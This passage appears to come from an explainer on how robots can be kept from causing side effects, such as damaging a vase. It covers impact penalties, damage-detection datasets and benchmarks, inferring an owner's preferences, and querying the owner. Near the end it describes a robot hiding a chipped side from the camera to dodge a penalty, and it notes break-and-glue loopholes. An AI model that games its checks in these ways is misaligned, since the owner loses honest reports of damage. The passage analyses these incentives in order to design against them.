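Turner's attainable utility preservation replaces states with auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty exactly. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the robot could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

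Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The robot then receives its reward for the real task minus λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s). Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a robot that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. But counting gains can also penalize a robot for finding glue in a house with a broken vase, because the glue may make it better able to pursue goals involving vases.

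Suppose first that every auxiliary goal is about displaying flowers in water. A chipped vase serves these goals as well as a whole one, so chipping it adds no penalty. If the robot has glue that makes a watertight repair, smashing the vase only delays the display, and the penalty is small. Without glue, the robot can no longer achieve any of these goals, and the penalty is large.

Now suppose every goal is about having the vase in the condition in which it left the kiln. Chipping or smashing the vase makes all of them impossible, even if it is glued back together. If instead nine goals are about water and one is about original condition, all equally valuable at the start, a chip affects one goal in ten, and so does a smash followed by a quick repair. Neither set of goals would protect the grandmother's vase from being replaced by a perfect copy. That would take a goal about this particular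 vase and a model that can tell it from the copy.

Turner and colleagues generated goals at random to avoid choosing them by hand. Each goal gives every state in the model a random value between 0 and 1. They tested the idea in five gridworlds, with a score of 1 for completing the task and a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect. One gridworld was based on the conveyor belt, with a vase that disappears if it reaches the wall. The full method had the best possible outcome in all five. An agent using relative reachability, with a baseline of never having acted, put the vase back on the belt. The researchers normally used 30 goals, but five were enough.

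They explain this by saying that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. They write that breaking a vase "interferes with every objective involving vases". That is plausible if the vase vanishes, but the florist can still achieve their objective with a chipped vase.

A penalty based on random goals also depends on the programmer's choice of states. A very patient robot can put the four-state vase into whichever reachable state has the highest value and leave it there. If each state has a random value between 0 and 1, the best of n reachable states is worth n/(n + 1) on average. With a whole vase, the robot can reach four states and expect 0.80. With a chipped vase it can reach three and expect 0.75, and with shards or a glued vase it can reach two and expect about 0.67. The penalty is therefore larger for smashing than for chipping, as it is under relative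 reachability.

If the programmer splits "shards" into 1,000 interchangeable arrangements, the average loss from smashing the vase falls from 0.13 to about 0.000002. Under a random goal, some arrangement of the shards will almost always have a value close to 1, so losing the "whole" state hardly matters. If the programmer merges "glued" with "whole", the loss is 0.

Turner and colleagues expected auxiliary goals with some relevance to a robot's work to do better than random ones in more realistic settings. In their example, a robot learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make things with factory equipment, and it keeps what it has learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The designer of the vase-handling lessons would then have decided how much a chip matters. If a chipped vase that stayed upright earned full marks in those lessons, the later penalty would not cover chips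 either.

The method has since worked in larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to SafeLife, a set of randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This is better evidence that the method scales than results from small grids, although SafeLife's cell patterns are not much like a glued vase.

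### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the robot to do something else later in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

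Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is γᴺ if the robot needs N steps to complete the task from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current job ends and 1 − γ before that. β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. The measure also limits the credit for each task to what a robot that had done nothing so far could achieve, which is meant to stop the robot from interfering with other people.

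The exact calculation kept the vase safe in their gridworld. They also tested a version in which a neural network estimates how quickly the robot could reach each goal. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode after training. In the last puzzle, the robot collects two coins, and two boxes stand in its way.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box in the way | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
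| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, estimated | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The older method, rewarding a return to the starting state, also gets a perfect score on the vase task. It fails on the other two tasks because they require some irreversible change, and after the first such change the robot has no reason to avoid more. The estimated version still hits the vase in about one episode in eight. The exact version ran out of memory when the researchers added a third box and a third coin.

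When the outcome of each action is certain, this reward gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability. The results for the four-state vase therefore apply here too, including that the robot has no reason to glue the shards.

Krakovna and colleagues say their approach replaces the problem of defining side effects with the simpler one of defining future tasks. It is simpler for a household, because an owner can probably say what the vase is for more easily than list every way to damage it. Their experiments, however, treat every state as an equally likely task. "Leave the vase in shards" then counts as much as "have a whole vase on the table", and counting 1,000 arrangements of the shards as separate states adds 999 tasks that no owner would set. The researchers suggest learning the task probabilities from people instead.

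### Smashing a vat to save a child

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a case close to the vase example. Its gridworlds are based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The robot receives 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.01 for each step, and can smash any vats next to it to clear a shorter path. The side-effect penalty is similar to Turner's, with random auxiliary goals, but counts only losses.

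In the simplest level, 3.8% of the vats survived when the robot had no penalty and 99.5% survived when it had one. In a harder level, the penalty raised survival less, from about half to two thirds. When the researchers put a person in the vat, the penalty on its own stopped the robot from rescuing them in almost every episode. After the researchers added a second term for how the robot's actions affect the person's prospects, the robot smashed the vat and freed the person in 99.8% of episodes.

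The results suggest that random goals can protect a breakable container without a rule written for it, and that this protection may need to be overridden when breaking the container is the right thing to do. They provide little evidence about damage short of smashing, because the grid has codes for empty cells, walls, goals and vats, but none for a vat that is cracked, chipped or mended.

Two papers from 2026 still mention these measures as background to other questions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as penalising departures from a baseline in which the agent often does nothing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which is about software agents that call tools, cites relative reachability as an approach from reinforcement learning.

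### What passing the vase test shows

Daniel Filan, who raised the objection about glued vases on AXRP, has also collected test cases for such measures. The first is the basic vase test, and Filan observes that almost any proposed impact measure passes it.

In the small room, any measure that gives a positive score to a broken vase and zero to the detour will pass once its weight, β, is large enough. State distance, unreachability, relative reachability and a simple count of broken vases all meet that condition. Researchers tend to choose β by trying several values. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight in 2018, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best. A pass therefore shows only that some weight makes the robot take the detour. The test can rule out a measure that fails at every weight, but it can't show which measure describes damage better.

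In Filan's second, harder test, the robot has already knocked over one vase, and another stands in its way. A measure that gives one fixed penalty for any damage would fail, because breaking the second vase wouldn't increase the penalty. Filan thought every method he knew of passed.

Relative reachability passes, but its margin shrinks with each vase broken. Suppose a room contains several vases, each either whole or broken beyond repair. Breaking one halves the number of states the robot can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues work out the case of two vases, where breaking the first adds a penalty of 1/2. By the same method, breaking the second adds 1/4. In a room with ten, the third adds 1/8 and the tenth adds 1/1,024. If each detour takes two moves and the robot incurs each penalty once, β has to be above 4 to protect the first vase, above 8 to protect the second and above 2,048 to protect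 the tenth. The measure therefore gives the least weight to the last surviving vase, and an owner would probably not agree that it matters least.

These measures free the designer from listing every kind of damage and from saying where a chip becomes a break, but the designer still has to decide how to treat the glued vase. With state distance, that decision is made by choosing features and their weights, and with relative reachability, by choosing the states. Attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward let the designer state the decision more openly by choosing goals or tasks, but if the goals are random or the tasks equally likely, it again depends on the choice of states.

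A more demanding vase test would have the robot wash a vase that it might chip, and give it a tube of glue. Under unreachability, a robot that had chipped the rim would have no reason to spare the rest of the vase. Under relative reachability, it would have a reason to avoid further damage, but no reason to mend a vase it had smashed. State distance could give it a reason to do both. The programmer would first have to decide whether a glued vase counts as a different state from one that was never broken, because relative reachability would protect the vase only if it does.

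## Learning what counts as damage from images and from people

Most people can pick a damaged vase out of a row of intact ones, although few could define "damaged". A designer could rely on that skill instead of writing a definition. People would label photographs of vases as damaged or undamaged, and a neural network would learn to predict their labels. The labels would determine how large a chip has to be before a vase counts as damaged, and whether a glued vase counts.

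### From a photograph to a penalty

A simple system of this kind works in four steps:

1. People label several thousand photographs of vases.
2. A network learns to estimate p, the probability that people would label a given photograph "damaged".
3. After each wash, the robot photographs the vase and the network computes p.
4. The robot loses 20 × p points.

Suppose the robot chips the rim and the network gives p = 0.9. The robot loses 18 points, although nobody told it how big a chip has to be to count as damage.

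If the robot instead causes a crack too fine for the camera to capture, the vase looks undamaged in the photograph. The network might give p = 0.05, so the robot would lose 1 point. More training photographs don't help, because the labellers couldn't see such cracks either.

A new style of vase can cause the opposite mistake. If the training photographs show only smooth rims, the network might give p = 0.7 for a vase that the potter made with a notch, and the robot loses 14 points even if it washes the vase without damaging it. The designer could avoid this by penalizing only the rise in p during the wash. But if the robot then chips the notched vase and p rises to 0.95, it loses only 5 points, compared with 17 for chipping a smooth-rimmed vase whose p rises from 0.05 to 0.9.

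The labellers may also disagree. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain small chip damage, and the designer gives each photograph the label that most of its labellers chose. A well-trained network's p for that chip then depends on how many labellers there were:

| Labellers per photograph | Share of these chips labelled "damaged" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12 points |
| 3 | 65% | 13 points |
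| 101 | 98% | Nearly 20 points |

The chip and people's opinions of it are the same in every row. A large panel turns a narrow majority into near-certainty, and if only 40% of people called the chip damage, a large panel would reduce the penalty to almost nothing. The designer has therefore set a cut-off after all, at the point where half the labellers call the chip damage.

A middling p can also have different causes. A value of 0.65 might mean that people disagree about a chip that everyone can see, or that they agree about chips but the photograph is blurred. The robot should ask the owner in the first case and take another photograph in the second, but it can't work out from p alone which case it is in.

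Both problems occur in real data. For *Kaputt*, Höfer, Henning and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of items in Amazon's warehouses and had three people label each item independently. The researchers later found some wrong labels. Sometimes nobody could tell from the picture whether the item was damaged, as with a stripe on a CD case that might be a crack or a reflection. In other cases, the labellers missed something subtle, such as powder on the tray beside a packet of detergent that looked sound. In others, everyone could see something unusual, but it wasn't clear whether it counted as a defect.

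### The instructions behind the labels

Labellers usually work from written instructions, so learning from their labels often still depends on a definition of damage. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of 9,900 photographs of data-centre hardware, defines an object as broken if its material is "cracked, snapped, missing, burnt or destroyed". Scratches and dust don't count. In Kaputt, which serves a retailer, dirt and scratches are one of seven types of defect. A scratched vase would therefore be defective under Kaputt's instructions but not under *E-Waste-Bench*'s. Each definition suits its project's purpose, but a network trained on either set of labels would apply the same standard in the owner's kitchen.

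Both sets of instructions also settle some of the harder cases. E-Waste-Bench labels a hard drive as broken even if its owner destroyed it on purpose to protect the data. By that standard, the vase that its owner drilled to make a lamp is broken too. But a server without its drives isn't labeled as broken, so a jar without its lid probably wouldn't count as broken either.

Kaputt has two levels of defect severity. A minor defect, such as a small dent in a cardboard box, leaves an item "not pristine but potentially acceptable". A major defect compromises the item's integrity or risks doing so, and a box with its lid fully open can qualify. An unmarked vase might therefore count as having a major defect because its box is open, while a vase with a small chip might have only a minor one.

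Even with instructions, people may not see the same damage. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a dataset of defects in bridges and similar structures, began with several non-experts labelling the same images. They disagreed mostly about whether there was a defect. They scored only 25% on a measure of whether they had marked the same defects, but when they did mark the same one, their outlines overlapped fairly well, at 68%. The project replaced independent voting with review by experts.

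Trained inspectors can do much better. For *PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), eight warehouse-trained people graded used phones with a written guideline, and two of them independently labelled each of 85 orders. Their agreement on the severity of cosmetic damage was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.94 for storage capacity, which people can read off a phone's screen. The two projects used different objects and different measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much the training helped. But a designer who wants consistent labels for chipped vases will probably need a guideline, and whoever writes it will have to decide how large a chip must be to count as damage.

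Labellers sometimes disagree before they consider damage. In 56% of the disagreements between E-Waste-Bench's labellers, one person assigned the image to a class and the other said that none applied. A picture of a heap of shards would raise the same difficulty, because a person has to accept that it shows a vase before labelling it "broken vase".

### What networks learn from damaged examples

With enough labels, a network can learn to recognise damage across a wide range of objects. The Kaputt dataset contains 238,421 images of 48,376 items, and people labelled about 100,000 of the images, of which 29,316 show a defect. No item appears in both the training set and the test set, so a network can't succeed by memorising items.

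The best network scored 94.27% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective item receives a higher damage score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 50%. This is strong evidence that a network can learn a general notion of damage from people's labels, without a separate rule for each kind of object.

A robot also has to decide how high a score must be before it acts. When Höfer and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1 in 100 sound items caused a false alarm, the same network found 59% of the defective items. False alarms often involved oddly shaped items or designs that resemble damage, such as a printed hole. The potter's notch is also a design that resembles damage.

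Performance also depended heavily on how many damaged examples the network saw. Nearly 30% of the labelled images in Kaputt show a defect, far more than a warehouse would normally produce, because the researchers collected items that workers had flagged and then used a classifier to search for more. When they reduced the share of defective items in training to 1%, the AUROC score fell to 74.4%. A household robot would have even fewer examples to learn from, since a careful one might wash vases for years before it had seen ten chips.

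### Learning only from sound objects

Factories also have few examples of damaged objects, and one response is to train a system only on undamaged ones. The system learns how an undamaged object normally looks and flags anything that looks different. This method, called *anomaly detection*, suits a production line, where thousands of identical bottles pass the same camera in the same position.

MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 images covering 15 kinds of object and surface, was the standard test for years. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025), a report on an anomaly-detection competition, describes MVTec AD as almost perfectly solved. Shi, He and colleagues, in *Omni-AD*, also consider the older tests saturated and offer a new one with about 35,000 images across 150 product categories.

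*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects, and objects that vary a great deal even when undamaged. The training images for each of the eight scenarios are free of defects, according to MVTec, the machine-vision company that hosts the dataset, while the test images include lighting that the system may not have seen before. When the dataset came out, the leading methods averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they marked the defective areas. A glass vase on a sunny windowsill poses some of the same difficulties, because it is transparent and the light on it changes.

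An anomaly is only something unusual, and an unusual vase may be undamaged. In MVTec AD 2, the system sees examples of normal variation in each scenario. But in the Kaputt tests, anomaly detectors with at most three pictures of an item for comparison did little better than guessing. PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with patches from undamaged examples, scored 54.69%. The detectors reacted to new poses, different packaging and background noise.

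A few damaged examples may be enough to improve detection. *ISP-AD* (2026), another industrial dataset, includes artificial defects that a system can learn from before real ones are available. Adding a small number of real defects then made the system better at telling sound items from defective ones, even when it hadn't seen that kind of defect before. A robot's manufacturer could similarly chip some cheap vases on purpose, so that owners don't have to supply the examples.

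### Comparing a vase with its own photograph

A photograph from the robot's first day in the house would show whether the gap in a rim was already there, but a network won't necessarily judge damage better with such pictures. In Kaputt, one system scored 92.47% without comparison pictures of the same product and 84.29% with them. Höfer and colleagues suspect that the system's simple way of averaging the images made learning harder.

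Some of the comparison pictures showed the item from another side or in different packaging, and a few showed a defective item. A robot could photograph the owner's own vase from fixed angles in good light, so its comparisons should be easier. The result still shows that, besides storing the first photograph, the system has to learn which differences between it and a later one matter.

### Asking a model that already knows about vases

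A vision-language model has already learned about vases from text and pictures, so it might judge damage without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MMAD* with 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of industrial products. The questions cover missing or misplaced parts as well as physical damage. In most of the tests, the models also saw a picture of a normal product.

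The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three kinds of question. GPT-4o had the best overall average of the models they tested.

| Question | GPT-4o | Ordinary people | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 68.6 | 86.9 | 95.2 |
| What effect could this defect have? | 83.4 | 81.5 | 94.2 |
| What kind of product is this? | 95.0 | 89.6 | 86.1 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first question and 25% on the others. The human scores come from only eight people and 177 questions, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the gap on the first question is large, and it disappears on the second, where respondents are told there is a defect. GPT-4o could work out what damage might lead to about as well as an ordinary person, but was much worse at noticing the damage.

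Jiang and colleagues gave several models written descriptions of normal products and their typical defects, but this didn't close that gap. The largest open model improved by about 17 percentage points at naming the type of defect, but its score for detecting one fell slightly. A clear definition of "chipped" would probably help a model like this describe a chip it had already found, but would help it much less in finding one.

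The Kaputt tests gave similar results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples of defective items, had an AUROC of 56.96%, the highest of any method not trained on the dataset. Another model, which matched each photograph against the words "damaged" and "undamaged", scored 50.44%, no better than guessing. The researchers noticed that one model sometimes seemed to read the text on a package and take it as a sign of a defect.

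*STATUS Bench* (2025) covers object states more generally and tests whether a model's answers are consistent. The model has to solve three related tasks about the same object, including identifying its state and recognising how that state has changed. Many open-weight models did no better than chance at getting all three right. Training on a related dataset of 13 million examples brought them up to about the level of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

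All three studies appeared in 2025, and some of the models they tested were already several years old, so the scores don't describe the best systems of late 2026. The difference between having general knowledge about damage and recognizing it in an image may still matter for a robot. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, the agent that never ran into the vase got part of its reward from a language model. This required only the general knowledge that people don't want vases broken, since the task involved no images and the grid had no chipped objects. A language model may similarly generate instructions for a robot to carry the porcelain before the plastic cups, without anyone mentioning fragility, and then fail to detect a fresh chip in the porcelain.

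### Following the pieces

Under whitelisting, the penalty for smashing a vase depended on which shards the robot linked to the vase. A system that tracks objects in video could learn those links from labels, but the labellers need a rule for what still counts as "the vase" after it breaks.

Suppose the vase breaks into 30 pieces, the largest of which has 40% of its surface, and the robot sweeps the other 29 into the bin. Under three possible rules, the labels would show:

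- **Every piece keeps the vase's label:** 60% of the vase has gone into the bin.
- **Only the largest piece keeps it:** the vase is still on the floor.
- **No piece keeps it:** the vase vanished when it broke, and nothing belonging to it went into the bin.

Only the first rule lets the robot learn that throwing away shards makes a repair harder. It also handles the glued vase sensibly, because the pieces keep the same labels through the repair. A copy gets a new label if the camera films the robot bringing it in, but it may not if the swap happens out of view.

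Missing pieces are also hard to detect, because a system has to know how many there were originally. In Kaputt, even networks with plenty of training struggled to notice when a unit was missing from a pack. A robot that first sees a vase after it has broken would also struggle to tell whether any shards are missing, unless it can try to fit them together.

### What an unbroken vase shows about its owner

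None of these systems learns whether a particular owner minds a chip in the vase. Shah and colleagues look for evidence of the owner's preferences in the state of the room. In their example, Alice has lived there for some time, and the vase is still unbroken when the robot arrives. She probably walked around the vase, which suggests that she cares about it.

The method treats Alice's preferences as a list of weights θ, one for each feature of the room, so that a state s is worth θᵀf(s), where f(s) lists the values of the features. For each possible θ, it calculates how probable the present room would be if Alice had acted on those preferences:

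p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum covers every history that ends in the observed state s₀. The robot looks for the weights that best explain the room and adds them to the reward for its own task.

In a simplified example, Alice has two equally short routes across the room, one of them through the vase. She never takes that route if she cares about the vase, and takes it half the time if she doesn't. The robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares. After she crosses once without breaking the vase, that probability rises to 1 / (1 + ½), or 67%. After five such crossings it is about 97%.

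If the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, it stays unbroken whether or not she cares about it, so the probability remains at 50%. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the vase was far from Alice's route, so the robot inferred a weight near zero for broken vases and then broke the vase on the way to its own goal. A penalty for changing the room's features protected that vase, and so did a penalty for making states unreachable.

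The robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider starting points from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. If there is an even chance that she started from such a place, one crossing in the simplified calculation gives a probability of 1 / (1 + ¾), or 57%. This is weaker evidence than when the vase certainly stood on her route. Likewise, in the ordinary vase room, the robot learned a smaller penalty for broken vases when it was uncertain about her starting point.

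The method can also identify which changes don't matter. In another gridworld, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot with a penalty for changing any feature immediately broke the train, because that kept the train's location the same. The robot that learned from the room put no weight on the train's location and a negative weight on breaking the train.

But the researchers supplied the features by hand, including the number of broken vases. The robot learned how much that number matters to Alice, not what makes a vase broken. If the feature ignores chips, the robot learns nothing about them from a cupboard full of chipped vases. If the feature includes chips, the robot might conclude that Alice doesn't mind them, when perhaps her children chipped the vases by accident. The robot also needs to know how the room changes over time. Suppose Alice breaks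 a vase every month and replaces it the same day. The robot finds no broken vases, and it will overestimate how carefully she treats them unless its model accounts for replacements.

### Asking before changing anything

A robot could instead ask the owner. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a 2018 conference paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, sorts the features of the world into three groups. The robot may change *free* features but not *locked* ones, and it treats *unknown* features as locked until the owner gives permission. In their example, some boxes blocking the robot's way might contain fragile objects, and only the owner knows what is inside.

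Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first drops any feature that it would have no reason to change whatever the answers were. It then chooses a single question about a limited number of the others. Suppose it may ask about only one feature and has three routes:

- a safe route of 10 moves;
- a route of 6 moves that requires moving a box;
- a route of 4 moves that dirties a carpet.

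If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box was free. The robot then takes the 10-move route, when asking about the box would have allowed a 6-move route, so it loses 4 moves. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet was free, and it loses 6 moves. The robot therefore asks about the carpet. Economists call this rule *minimax regret* because it minimizes the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong question.

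A poor question makes the robot slower but no less safe, because the robot may not change any feature it hasn't asked about. In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid, the method found questions as good as those found by exhaustive search, in less time. The trials involved dirty carpets but no fragile objects.

The approach works well for questions like "may I move this box?" but is harder to use for a vase that the robot has to wash. If the vase's condition is locked, the robot can't wash it, because it must avoid every action that has any chance of changing that condition. If the condition is free, the robot may smash the vase. Zhang and colleagues mention finer permissions, such as letting the robot move a box only a short distance, or open a door if it closes the door afterwards. An owner could also permit faint scratches but not chips, if the model represents them separately. If the owner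 let the robot change the vase's condition and restore it later, the robot might break the vase and glue it, which is also the weakness of Weld and Etzioni's restore rule.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or can prove that none exists. If it found that it couldn't wash a fragile vase without some risk, it could tell the owner before starting.

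### Damage that the model doesn't describe

A robot can't ask its owner about damage if it doesn't know what to ask. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews methods for handling side effects that occur because the robot's model leaves something out. The paper distinguishes noticing a change from knowing that it is unwanted. For example, a robot may see the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds.

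In one method, the robot learns a penalty from people's feedback after it has begun work. It may never observe the damage itself. It only learns that certain actions in certain situations lead to complaints, so it could learn to avoid knocking a vase against the tap without having any concept of a hairline crack.

The method puts the task first and allows a fixed amount of delay, called *slack*, for avoiding side effects. Suppose the fastest wash takes 10 moves and the slack is 3. The robot will choose a careful wash that takes 12 moves, but not one that takes 14, no matter how much damage it would prevent. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that this makes the method unsuitable where safety is critical. An owner might reasonably use it to wash jam jars but not an heirloom.

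Feedback also can't fully make up for a missing feature. Suppose half the vases in a house have thin walls, a hurried wash chips one thin vase in five and never chips a thick one, and the owner deducts 20 points for a chip. With an ordinary penalty subtracted from the reward, the robot's behaviour depends on whether its model records thickness:

| | Expected penalty, thin vase | Expected penalty, thick vase | If hurrying saves 3 points |
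|---|---|---|---|
| Model records thickness | 4 | 0 | Careful with thin vases only |
| Model doesn't record it | 2 | 2 | Hurries with every vase |

In the second row, the robot has learned the average correctly but still chips the thin vases. More complaints don't help, because the robot can't connect them with thin walls.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that feedback may be biased or late. An owner may complain only about a favourite vase. If the robot chips a vase on Monday and the owner doesn't notice until Friday, the robot may attribute the chip to Friday's careful wash and learn to avoid careful washing.

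### What people use besides the picture

The best argument for learning is that people use "intact" competently without a definition, so their judgements may contain distinctions that no designer would think to write down. The results from Kaputt support this, at least where many people have labelled many damaged things. But people judging a vase at home turn it round, run a finger along the rim, remember where it came from and ask whose it is. Someone labelling photographs can do none of this, so the labels contain only part of the skill the designer wanted to copy.

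The eight cases show how much depends on the rest:

| Case | What a clear photograph can show | What the owner may be able to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen crack | Nothing unusual | Nothing, until it leaks |
| 2. Chipped rim | The chip | Whether it matters |
| 3. All the shards on the floor | That something broke | Whether to keep them |
| 4. Shards lost or ground up | Powder or a bare floor | What used to be there |
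| 5. Glued vase | Seams, if the repair is visible | Whether the repair is good enough |
| 6. Identical replacement | A sound vase | Whether only the original will do |
| 7. Vase made with a notch | A gap in the rim | That the potter made it |
| 8. Vase drilled for a lamp | A hole | Who drilled it, and why |

A robot that loses points for damage visible in photographs also has a reason to turn a chipped side of the vase towards the wall. PhoneValue-Bench's procedure suggests a partial remedy. Its inspectors first record which of six standard views of a phone are present and readable, mark defects only on those, and leave a field blank when they would otherwise have to guess. A household system could record an unseen side of the vase as unknown. If the robot loses as many points for an unknown side as for a damaged one, it gains nothing by hiding a chip and has good reason to show the camera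 every side of a vase it has washed safely.
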